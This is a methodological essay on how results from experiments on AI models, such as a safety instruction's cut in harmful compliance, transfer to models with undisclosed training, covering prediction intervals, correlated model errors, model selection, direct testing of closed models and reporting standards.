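A sensitivity analysis requires researchers to guess a hidden trait's strength and how unevenly it is distributed. They could instead test an intervention in many models and see how much its effect varies. If a hidden difference in training among the tested models changes the effect, it will widen the spread of the results, even if nobody can identify it. If the effect hardly varies, the next model may respond similarly, regardless of what its developer has kept secret.

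### From spread to forecast

Medical researchers use random-effects meta-analysis to combine trials whose true effects may differ. They treat each trial's effect as a draw from a larger population of effects. For AI models, the effect in model i is

τᵢ = μ + eᵢ,

where μ is the population average and eᵢ is the amount by which model i departs from it. Everything undisclosed about a model's training goes into eᵢ. The usual assumption is that eᵢ follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of ω. Statisticians normally write τ for ω, but τ already stands for the effect here.

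Someone who is about to buy one model needs a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the effect in one further model drawn from the same population. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the standard formula, which in this notation is

μ̂ ± t × √(ω̂² + SE²).

Hats mark estimates, and SE is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is larger than the normal curve's 1.96 because ω is estimated from only a few models.

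Suppose researchers test the safety fine-tune in ten models, eight with the trait U and two without, and measure each model's effect exactly. The cuts in harmful compliance are 20 points in eight models and 4 points in two. Their average is 16.8, their standard deviation is 6.75, and SE is 6.75/√10, or 2.13. With nine degrees of freedom t is 2.26, so the 95 percent prediction interval is

16.8 ± 2.26 × √(6.75² + 2.13²) = 16.8 ± 16.0,

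or 0.8 to 32.8 points. The published formula has one degree of freedom fewer, which widens the interval slightly, to between 0.5 and 33.1. The bias function in the previous section also gave 0.8 to 32.8, but only by coincidence.

The confidence interval for the average is much narrower, at 12.0 to 21.6 points. A hospital that mistook it for a forecast would expect a cut of at least 12 points from its new model but might get only 4. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter by Deeks, Higgins and colleagues in the handbook for Cochrane's medical reviews, recommends prediction intervals for showing how much effects vary between studies.

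Real experiments also have sampling error, so researchers need several runs of each model. Otherwise, they will mistake variation between runs, which was large in OLMo 2, for differences between models.

### Two clusters and a bell curve

The upper end of the interval, 32.8 points, is well above the largest cut any model can show. The formula assumes that the effects follow a normal curve, which is symmetrical, so the two models far below the average widen the interval equally in both directions. The effects actually form two clusters, and testing more models in the same proportions doesn't correct the mistake.

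| Models tested (hypothetical) | Average cut | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 with U, 2 without | 16.8 | 12.0 to 21.6 | 0.8 to 32.8 |
| 80 with U, 20 without | 16.8 | 15.5 to 18.1 | 4.0 to 29.6 |
| 800 with U, 200 without | 16.8 | 16.4 to 17.2 | 4.2 to 29.4 |
| 10 with U, none without | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With 1,000 models, the lower end of the prediction interval rises above 4, so the interval excludes the effect in every model without U. It then contains the effect in 80 percent of models, below the nominal 95 percent.

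With ten models, coverage depends on the sample. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* defines coverage as an average over all the data sets that researchers might have obtained. If 80 percent of a population has U and researchers draw ten models at random, that average is about 92 percent. The interval nearly always contains the true cut for a target with U, but it does so only 62 percent of the time for a target without U, whose buyers most need a warning. This happens because a sample with at most one model without U gives an interval that stops short of 4.

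Milder departures from the normal curve cause smaller errors. In simulations, *Causally-Interpretable Random-Effects Meta-Analysis* (2023) found that a standard 95 percent interval based on ten studies contained the next effect 94.3 percent of the time when the effects followed a normal curve, and 89.7 percent when they had a long tail on one side. None of the four distributions tested had two separate clusters.

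Even when the curve is normal, a handful of studies gives a poor estimate of ω. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) found that the standard interval's coverage could fall far below its nominal level in realistic conditions. A newer method, from Noma and Schwarzer's *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026), draws many plausible values of ω² (the variance between studies), then an average effect for each, and finally a future effect. It takes the interval from the middle of those simulated future effects. The method still assumes normal curves, and in their simulations it kept or improved coverage with slightly wider intervals.

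Researchers do not need the curve. If the ten tested models and the target are all random draws from one population, each of the eleven is equally likely to show the smallest cut. The chance that the target's cut is smaller than any yet seen is then at most 1 in 11, or 9 percent. Testing nineteen models would lower it to 5 percent. This bound is more useful to the hospital than the range of 0.8 to 32.8, and it requires only that the target be a random draw.

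### When every tested model has the trait

Now suppose all ten tested models have U. Every cut is 20 points, so the prediction interval shrinks to a single value, 20. If the target lacks U, its true cut is 4 points, and the forecast is 16 points too high.

This could happen by chance. If 80 percent of the models in a population have U, ten models drawn at random will all have it about 11 percent of the time. Researchers can allow for this. If ten random draws all have a trait, then with 95 percent confidence at most 26 percent of the population lacks it. With 59 such draws, that limit falls to 5 percent.

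No such calculation helps if the tested models share the trait for a reason that doesn't apply to the target. An experiment that alters weights includes only open models, and these may share anything that comes with being open. For example, OpenAI lists information from its users among its training data, while a university that publishes its whole corpus may have nothing comparable. A hundred open models would agree with one another as closely as ten do, but testing the other ninety would reveal nothing more about the effect of user data.

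Agreement among tested models is evidence about the target model only if the tested models could have differed in the way the target does. Researchers can't check this directly for an undisclosed trait, but they can ask whether observed traits indicate how different the hidden ones are.

### What sixty-five sites showed

The best evidence on this question comes from Jin and colleagues, who used repeated psychology experiments to predict one site's result from another's. Their data came from the Pipeline project, in which 25 laboratories tested 10 hypotheses about moral judgement in 29 populations, and from Many Labs 1, in which teams at 36 sites repeated well-known findings, such as the effect of describing the same choice as a gain or a loss.

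After the researchers reweighted the participants to match the target site's recorded traits, too many results still fell outside the 95 percent prediction intervals. Sometimes the intervals contained fewer results than when the researchers assumed that the sites did not differ, because the adjustment understated the remaining uncertainty. Reweighting also did not reliably move the estimates closer to the true results. Jin and colleagues cite similar findings by Lu and co-authors, who could attribute less than 10 percent of the differences between welfare-to-work sites to the participants' characteristics.

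Their more hopeful finding concerns the size of the differences. They measured how far two sites differed on L recorded traits as

D = √( (1/L) Σ (difference in averages)² / variance ),

where the sum runs over the traits. They also put the hidden difference (the part of the gap in results that the recorded traits could not explain) on a standard scale, by dividing it by the standard deviation s of what those traits left unexplained in the individual data. The hidden difference was usually no larger than D. It also tended to be larger where D was larger, so the recorded traits predicted how far off a result might be, even though they didn't explain why.

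This gives a prediction interval of the reweighted estimate plus or minus D × s. For example, if two sites differ by 0.3 standard deviations in average age and 0.4 in average education, D is about 0.35. With s = 20 and a reweighted estimate of 12, the interval runs from 4.9 to 19.1. Such intervals reached the intended 95 percent coverage for most hypotheses. Worst-case bounds, which assume hidden differences are as damaging as a set limit allows, also reached it but were much wider. Jin and colleagues had even set that limit using the actual differences between sites, which nobody would know in practice.

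They could shorten their own intervals further by using other experiments at the same sites to estimate the usual ratio of hidden to measured differences. Coverage stayed close to 95 percent.

### Many small accidents

Jin and colleagues offer a theory of why the measured difference should bound the hidden one. Divide the source population into many small groups of similar people. To get the target population, multiply the size of each group by its own random positive number. These multipliers represent countless accidents of recruitment and procedure, and they affect recorded and unrecorded traits alike. The two squared differences then have typical sizes of

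measured: 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + δ²

hidden: 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + δ² × R,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of participants, δ is the strength of the accidents, and R is a proportion between 0 and 1. R is below 1 because some of the variation in the data comes from the assignment of treatment, which the experimenters control and the accidents don't touch. The hidden difference therefore tends to be the smaller one.

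The derivation requires many small, undirected differences, so Jin and colleagues apply their results only to studies in which experimenters try to keep everything the same and fail in minor ways. They do not expect the theory to fit studies whose organisers deliberately recruit students at one site and middle-aged people at another, or change the experimental materials. If two populations match exactly on every recorded trait but differ on hidden ones, the method can't gauge that difference. Jin and colleagues write that researchers may then need a worst-case analysis.

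They did test four hypotheses on one set of deliberately varied populations, made up of 13 online and offline panels. The measured difference again bounded the hidden one in most comparisons, by a wider margin than before. They attribute the wider margin to the organisers choosing panels that differed in visible ways, which enlarged the measured difference more than the hidden one.

### Do AI models differ by accident?

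Some differences between AI models are accidents of this kind, such as those caused by random starting weights, the order of the training data and small software faults. But developers choose the corpus and the post-training recipe, and a single choice can have a large effect in the direction they intend, as Tice and colleagues found when they added stories of well-behaved AI.

The method still worked in the 13 panels despite the organisers' deliberate choices, but those choices varied traits that everyone could see. Developers of closed models vary data and rewards that they keep secret. By the same reasoning, we should then expect the opposite error, with too small a measured difference and too narrow an interval.

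Competition makes this worse because developers aim for high scores on the same published tests, so two products may match in price, release date and score but have been trained on very different text. D would then be close to zero and the interval close to a single point. Giving both models identical prompts creates a similar problem, because the measured difference between the prompt sets is zero by design. Both situations resemble the matched populations for which Jin and colleagues consider their method unusable.

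The theory also fails for a single closed model, for the same reason that the marginal sensitivity model does. If the closed model lacks U, the models that have U should get zero weight, and multiplying their weight by a positive number can't reduce it to zero.

The version that learns from earlier experiments looks more promising for AI. Researchers could run many prompting experiments on the closed model and on a set of open ones, measure how much the results usually differ, and use those differences to set the width of the interval for the next experiment. This would be reasonable if the next experiment tests another prompt, but much riskier if it tests a fine-tune, because the training choices that affect how a model responds to instructions may not be the ones that affect how it responds to new training.

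### How many models is ten?

Both the random-effects formula and the 1-in-11 argument treat the tested models as independent draws, but developers start from similar web text, build on one another's released weights and sometimes train on one another's outputs. Several studies have also found that different models make the same mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers may have leaked into training left the correlation at 0.78. Unforeseeable events push all forecasters' errors in the same direction, but this applies to people as well as models.

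Models can make the same errors without shared ancestry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, as shared ancestry would predict. It was also higher between accurate models, perhaps because some wrong answers are nearly right and any capable model tends to choose them.

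*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. Between pairs of models, the average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others, and the study did not identify a cause of the correlation. In three of its four comparisons, pooling 14 or 15 models barely reduced the shared bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk almost fourfold.

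Statisticians express the cost of such dependence as an effective number of observations,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information about the average as 1.8 independent ones. However many models researchers add, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied this idea to five models that judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The number of models voting yes varied 3.1 times as much from package to package as it would have if the votes were independent. The paper concluded that the five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations, with a correlation of about 0.52 between their votes. The 1.6 figure is probably too low, because the calculation also counts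 agreement on right answers as dependence, so five models that never made a mistake would count as one.

A prediction interval depends on whether an intervention has similar effects in different models, which none of these studies measured. Two models can give the same wrong answers and still respond differently to training, as Qwen and Llama did to random rewards. The correlations are a reason to doubt that ten models are independent draws, but researchers can't simply insert 0.77 into the formula for effects.

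If effects are correlated among the tested models, the accuracy of the prediction interval depends on the target model. Suppose the effects are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 among ten tested models, because half of their variance comes from something all ten share. These models then differ from one another less than models in general do, so the spread among them understates ω. The prediction interval still works for a target with the same background, because the shared component is the same. For an unrelated target, the interval's coverage falls from 95 to about 79 percent, and it would have to be about 1.7 times as wide to restore 95 percent coverage. Tests on a set of models derived from Qwen may therefore predict the effect in the next Qwen derivative well but predict the effect in Claude poorly.

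In an extreme case, the eight models with U are all fine-tuned versions of one base model, and the two without U are fine-tuned versions of another. If pretraining alone determines U, the researchers have effectively tested two models instead of ten. A prediction interval calculated from two effects, 20 and 4 points, runs from −164 to 188 points, which covers every possible effect because no cut can exceed 100 points.

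### Which models to test

Researchers often test whichever models they can easily download and run. Work on where to hold field experiments suggests that they could learn more by choosing models deliberately. Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, used data from South Asia to compare ways of choosing sites for experiments that inform policy elsewhere. Choosing sites at random, or choosing those with the largest expected effects, led to much worse policies than the best choice of sites did. Someone who studies reinforcement learning only in Qwen-Math, because it improves so readily, is likewise choosing by largest expected effect.

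The best choice of models to test depends on the purpose. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) proposes picking a fixed number of sites so that the places where the policy might apply are, on average, as close as possible to a tested one. This suits a regulator who wants reasonable forecasts for a known set of models. For researchers who want to learn how effects vary, *From Local to Global* (2019) instead recommends adding the sites that differ most from those already tested across all recorded traits, because existing evidence predicts results at those sites worst.

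Both approaches need records of the traits that matter, and few are available for closed models. Testing many models is therefore better suited to finding out which traits change an effect and by how much, which researchers can do using open models with published training data. To apply the findings to a closed model, they would still need the developer to disclose the trait's value, or a proxy for it.

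The balance between models with and without U matters more than the total number of models when estimating U's effect. Suppose that cuts also vary a little for other reasons, so researchers have to average over models to estimate the 16-point difference that U makes. The variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of models with and without U. This sum is 0.625 for the original ten models, split eight and two, and 0.4 for ten models split evenly. Seven models split four and three (0.58) give a slightly more precise estimate than the original ten. If all ten models have U, researchers can't estimate the difference.

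To get such a balance, researchers have to know which models have the trait or create the difference themselves, as Tice and colleagues did in pretraining and Clay and colleagues did more cheaply by fine-tuning. They should also include models from several developers, because a contrast found in one company's models may depend on something else about how that company trains them. Evidence is mixed on whether models from the same developer make similar errors, but including more developers takes little extra work where suitable open models exist.

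The random-effects formula is unsuitable for a set of models deliberately balanced on U. With five models that have U and five that lack it, the average cut is 12 points and the prediction interval runs from −8 to 32, but both figures reflect the researchers' decision to split the set evenly. They should report the cut separately for models with and without U.

Researchers who publish a prediction interval can test it by leaving out one developer at a time. They calculate the interval from the other developers' models and check whether it contains the effects in the models left out, much as Jin and colleagues predicted one site from another. The interval fails this test when the two base models, which lack U, are left out. The remaining models give an interval that contains only one value, 20 points, while the cut in both base models is 4 points.

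## Which conclusions about closed models hold without disclosure?

Researchers who can test an intervention on a closed model don't need to generalize from results on other models. Outsiders usually can't fine-tune a closed model for safety, but anyone who can query it can put a safety instruction before each request and compare how often the model complies with and without the instruction.

### Testing the target itself

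Suppose such an instruction halves harmful compliance, from 40 to 20 percent in a model with the trait U and from 8 to 4 percent in a model without it. A hospital collects 2,000 harmful requests, adds the instruction to a random half of them and sends them all to the model it has bought. The model's training is the same for both halves, so

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = τ(u),

where A = 1 marks the requests with the instruction and u is the model's own value of U. The hospital doesn't need to know u. The hidden trait affects the size of the result, but it doesn't bias the result, because τ(u) is exactly what the hospital wants to measure. If the model has U, the hospital should find a cut of about 20 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 24. If the model lacks U, the cut should be about 4 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 6.

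This works only if the model's training stays the same during the test. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, warns that a silent update between two rounds of data collection can look like an effect of the treatment. The hospital can avoid this confusion by sending the two kinds of request in random order. Lin also warns against treating many answers from one model as if they came from different participants. If the hospital collected 100 answers to each of 20 requests, it would have 2,000 answers but evidence about only 20 requests.

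### The limits of a direct test

A direct test measures the effect in one version of a model and in one setting, including details of the setting that researchers might not think to report. Lin describes an experiment in which GPT models seemed to hold human-like moral preferences, but many of these reversed when other researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Lin also cites work in which trivial changes to a prompt's format changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The hospital should therefore test several wordings of its instruction and report how much the effect varies between them.

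When training data is undisclosed, a result may also not hold for new questions. Suppose telling a model to reason step by step raises its accuracy by 2 points on questions it memorised in training and by 12 points on questions it has never seen. If the test has equal numbers of each, it will show an average gain of 7 points. That figure is correct for the test questions, but the gain on new ones will be 12 points. The best precaution is to write new questions for the test.

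A direct test also doesn't show why the effect occurs. A hospital that measures a 20-point cut doesn't know which part of the training produced it, so it can't tell whether the cut will last after the next update.

Outside researchers can't test many interventions on closed models because the tests require access to the weights. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required this access. They also reviewed more than 130 publications on closed models to compare what researchers do with and without the weights. When an experiment needs a closed model's weights, outside researchers can either transport a result from open models or ask the developer to run the experiment.

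### What different research aims require

Whether a closed model is adequate depends on what researchers want to conclude. Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models generally unsuitable for evaluation, comparison and interpretability. They make exceptions for showing that some system can do a task, producing solutions that people can check, and studying how AI products affect people and society. The table applies their analysis to six aims, dividing interpretability into explanations based on a model's answers and those based on its internal signals.

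| Research aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Suitable | Suitable |
| Verifiable solution | Suitable | Suitable |
| Evaluation | Limited and noisy scores only | Enough information |
| Comparison | Generally unsuitable, except as an unstable upper baseline | Enough information |
| Behavioural explanation | Same problems as evaluation | Often enough, but not for questions about training |
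| Mechanistic explanation | Impossible without internal signals | Enough for many questions; some also need training data and checkpoints |

Existence proofs hold without disclosure. If a model gave dangerous instructions on a certain day, no later disclosure about its training can change that fact. But researchers must be careful not to claim that such a proof explains the behavior. *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023) discusses reports that ChatGPT could play chess, though badly. That ability is surprising if the model learned only from ordinary prose, but not if its training data included many chess games. The games people played with ChatGPT show that the system could produce plausible moves, but not how it came to do so.

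Researchers can't prove in the same way that a behaviour never occurs. If a model refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests drawn at random from a population, its true rate of compliance with such requests could be as high as 0.3 percent (95 percent confidence). At that rate, a service that received a million similar requests a day would comply with 3,000 of them. The result is also weak evidence about how the model responds to requests from a different population, such as ones written by people trying to get around the refusals.

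**Verifiable solutions.** Michaelov and colleagues give the example of people and models working together on a mathematical proof. A mathematician can check the proof without knowing how the model was trained. A proof that passes this check is correct even if the training data already contained it, though it may not be new.

The same reasoning covers some uses of a model as a research tool. Suppose a political scientist has a closed model classify 10,000 speeches, then has people classify a random sample of 500 and finds that the model classified 90 percent of those correctly. Its accuracy on the whole set is about 90 percent, give or take 2.6 points, however it was trained. Lin agrees that classifying text may require evidence only of accuracy and reliability, while stronger claims about a model require more. The labels remain usable after the developer retires the model, though nobody could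 then use it to classify more speeches.

Michaelov and colleagues' main objection to evaluating closed models is that they return text but usually not the probability of every possible word. In their example, Marissa forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with something instead. Researchers want to know whether a model gives a higher probability to "leaves", which is unusual but would work, than to "water", which is impossible. The model's most likely answer may be neither word. Researchers could ask the model which sentence makes more sense, but this is a different task, and earlier work suggests it favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

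This is a good argument against using a closed model to study what language models understand about the physical world. It is much weaker for a hospital that wants to know how often a product gives harmful answers, since its patients will also see only the text. The hidden filters and instructions around the model make it hard to tell what produced a result, but they are part of the product the hospital is evaluating. Michaelov and colleagues accept in their checklist for authors that text output can be enough to calculate a benchmark score. Their general verdict on evaluation therefore holds for most claims about a model's abilities, but it is too broad for claims about a particular product on a particular date.

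A buyer can give two products the same new questions and choose the one that answers more of them correctly. A researcher with a new training method usually wants to claim that the method caused an improvement over another model. Rogers gives three reasons why comparison with a closed model can't support that claim: the developer may already be using a similar method, any difference in scores could come from the models' size, data or settings, and either model may have trained on the test questions. Rogers therefore regards GPT-4's scores only as evidence that some unspecified combination of methods and data can reach them, and Michaelov and colleagues conclude much the same.

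Open weights don't fully answer these objections, as the dispute over random rewards in Qwen and Llama showed. Michaelov and colleagues consider open weights sufficient for comparing models, but acknowledge that unknown overlap between training data and the test can seriously distort results. Comparisons that attribute a difference to training are safest with fully open models.

Researchers can often find out which features of a prompt cause a closed model's answer. The relabelling experiment that Lin describes showed, without any information about training, that option labels changed the models' moral choices. It is harder to show that a model's own traits explain its answers. Lin cites evidence that models may agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", and points out that questions from published personality tests may be in the training data. A consistent personality score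 could then reflect memorised text. Without access to the training data, researchers can conclude that the model answers the questionnaire consistently, but not that it has the personality.

To explain an answer mechanistically, researchers have to read the internal signals that produce it and usually change them, as Yan and colleagues did in Qwen. Outsiders can do both in an open-weight model but neither in a closed one. To learn which training data created the mechanism, they also need the data and often checkpoints from during training. Michaelov and colleagues add that repeating the training from different random starting points, which is rarely affordable for a large model, can support stronger conclusions.

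### Should scientists use closed models?

In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 with almost no technical details, Rogers proposed in a post that reviewers should not require researchers to compare their work with any model that isn't open and reasonably reproducible. Rogers counts a model as open only if its developers document the training data for each version and let people download and share the model. By that definition, open-weight models such as Qwen2.5, whose training corpus is secret, are closed.

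The proposed rule would limit only what reviewers may demand, but Rogers also claims more broadly that researchers cannot meaningfully study closed models. In the same post, Rogers calls independent analysis of commercial systems strictly necessary. These positions are compatible if the first concerns research into language models in general and the second concerns the effects of particular products. Testing a product directly can support a conclusion about that product even when the test contributes little to a general theory.

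In *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) would accept closed models if researchers explain why they need them. Spirling had earlier objected that nobody outside the companies knows which documents the models trained on, and that the companies can change the data at any time. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, he wanted researchers to build open models together instead. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin and colleagues (2026), including Palmer, ask psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise how they report their methods.

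Blankvoort (2026) recalls in *The benefits of open-source AI* that nearly a hundred papers had used Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, when OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue the model. Blankvoort still sees a limited role for research on proprietary models. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) does too, and suggests that every study of a proprietary model include at least one open model. Later researchers could then rerun the open model's part of the study, but this wouldn't show that the closed model's result was right, since the two models might respond differently.

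The main argument for studying closed models is that so many people use them. Michaelov and colleagues say that research on how AI affects individuals and society should generally examine the systems people use, and they compare such research to earlier studies of gender bias in Google Translate. Mozilla Foundation's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* argues that outside scrutiny matters more as companies build these models into more products, and that it can help the public trust that a model has been rigorously tested. An open model can't replace the product in this kind of research, because a study of Olmo 3, for example, would not reveal whether a closed chatbot misleads patients.

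Convenience and quality are weaker justifications for using a closed model. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) compared five models that run on a researcher's own computer with four commercial ones on 34 political science text classification tasks. When the best model of each kind was chosen for each task, the local model did at least as well on nine tasks and the commercial model was more accurate on the other 25. The local models were often competitive on those too, especially the simpler ones, so a researcher can't assume that only a commercial model will do. Whether a commercial model's extra accuracy justifies using it depends on the size of the gain and how much errors matter to the study.

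Cost can also be a reason to use a closed model, because a large open-weight model needs expensive hardware. Michaelov and colleagues reply that companies now host open-weight models cheaply, and say this solves the versioning problem. Monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues suggests that hosts also change models without announcing it, but a later researcher can still download the original weights and run them elsewhere.

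Rogers warns that even when researchers have good reason to study a product, if they publish examples of biased or harmful answers, the developer may correct those examples and leave the cause in place. Rogers cites DALL-E 2, an image generator whose developer made its pictures look more diverse by randomly adding words about gender and identity to users' requests. Rogers would therefore prefer studies of how products affect users, and documented cases of real harm, which are harder to answer with a quick correction. But other researchers can't check a finding without examples, and users benefit when a developer corrects even some harmful answers. Publishing some of the test examples and keeping the rest secret is a reasonable compromise.

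### One claim in three forms

A hypothetical paper tests a safety instruction on one closed product, Model M, and concludes that the instruction "halves harmful compliance in large language models." The experiment covered one model, so it can't support a claim about language models in general. The paper could instead make any of three narrower claims.

- **Existence claim:** "A safety instruction can stop at least one commercial model from carrying out a harmful request. On 12 May 2026, we sent Model M the same request 20 times in random order. It complied all ten times without the instruction and refused all ten times with it."
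- **Claim about a dated version:** "In the 4 May 2026 version of Model M, the instruction cut compliance from 40 to 20 percent (95 percent interval for the cut: 16 to 24 points). We sent 2,000 English requests through the developer's interface on 12–14 May, with web search off and all other settings at their defaults."
- **Transported claim:** "We expect the instruction to cut compliance by about 15 points in Model N, which we could not test because only its developer's partners have access. The developer reports that Model N complies with 30 percent of similar requests. We assume that the instruction halves compliance in Model N, as it did in Model M. We do not know whether the two developers trained their models equally strongly to obey such instructions."

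Testing the existence claim requires several answers because a model's answers vary by chance. If the instruction had no effect, the random ordering would separate ten refusals from ten compliant answers this completely, in either direction, only about once in 92,000 experiments (2/184,756). This is very strong evidence that the instruction works on this request, but it does not show how often the instruction works on others.

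The claim about a dated version gives the size of the effect and would be the most useful of the three to a hospital that uses the same version for similar requests. It remains true after the developer updates Model M, though it may no longer describe the version being sold.

Only the claim that extends the result from Model M to Model N depends on undisclosed training. The predicted cut for Model N is 15 points because the researchers chose the ratio scale and a baseline of 30 percent. With the difference scale, the same experiment would give a predicted cut of 20 points. A reader who thinks Model N's developer put less effort into training it to obey instructions can reject the prediction and still accept the result for Model M.

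### What a paper should report

Michaelov and colleagues' checklist requires authors to state whether their paper makes claims that go beyond what one system did at one time. If it does, they must also say whether readers can identify the system, whether it is stable and available for others to test, and whether enough is known about it to support the claim. Michaelov and colleagues would let reviewers reject a paper that relies on closed models without addressing these problems.

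To apply the result to another model, a reader also needs to know which assumptions the prediction depends on and how wrong they could be. The following entries would cover the claim about the other model.

| Item to report | Entry in the hypothetical paper |
|---|---|
| Exact version and dates | Model M, version of 4 May 2026, tested 12–14 May; Model N, version named in the developer's report |
| Known modifiers | Baseline compliance in both models; language of the requests |
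| Assumed modifiers | Similar mix of requests; no filter in Model N that already blocks what the instruction would prevent |
| Unknown modifiers | How strongly each developer trained its model to obey instructions |
| Value that would overturn the conclusion | Model N keeps more than 83% of its compliance when given the instruction |
| Test to repeat on a new version | 1,000 unused requests, half with the instruction, in random order |

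Suppose a hospital will rely on the instruction only if it cuts compliance by at least 5 points. Model N's compliance starts at 30 percent, so it must fall to 25 percent or lower, which is at most 83 percent of its starting level. The researchers assumed that it would fall to half its starting level. Readers can't look up the true figure, but they can compare 83 percent with the results for other models. If ten varied models kept between 40 and 60 percent of their original compliance, it would be fairly safe to conclude that the instruction meets the hospital's requirement for Model N, unless something about Model N's training distinguished it from all ten.

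The repeat test needs unused requests because anything researchers send to a closed model may end up in its training data. Rogers notes that opting out of data collection isn't enough to protect a public test, since one careless user could submit the questions. The researchers should therefore collect 3,000 requests at the start, choose 2,000 at random for the first test, and neither publish the other 1,000 nor send them to any developer. With 500 requests in each half, the repeat test would measure a 20-point cut to within about 5.5 points, which is enough to show that the cut has shrunk to 4 points but not that it has shrunk to 17.

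The unused requests can also reveal a narrow correction of the kind Rogers describes. Suppose that after an update, and without the instruction, Model M complies with 5 percent of the published requests but still with 40 percent of the unused ones. The researchers divided the requests into the two sets at random, so a gap that large would mean the developer had fixed the published examples without making the model much safer.
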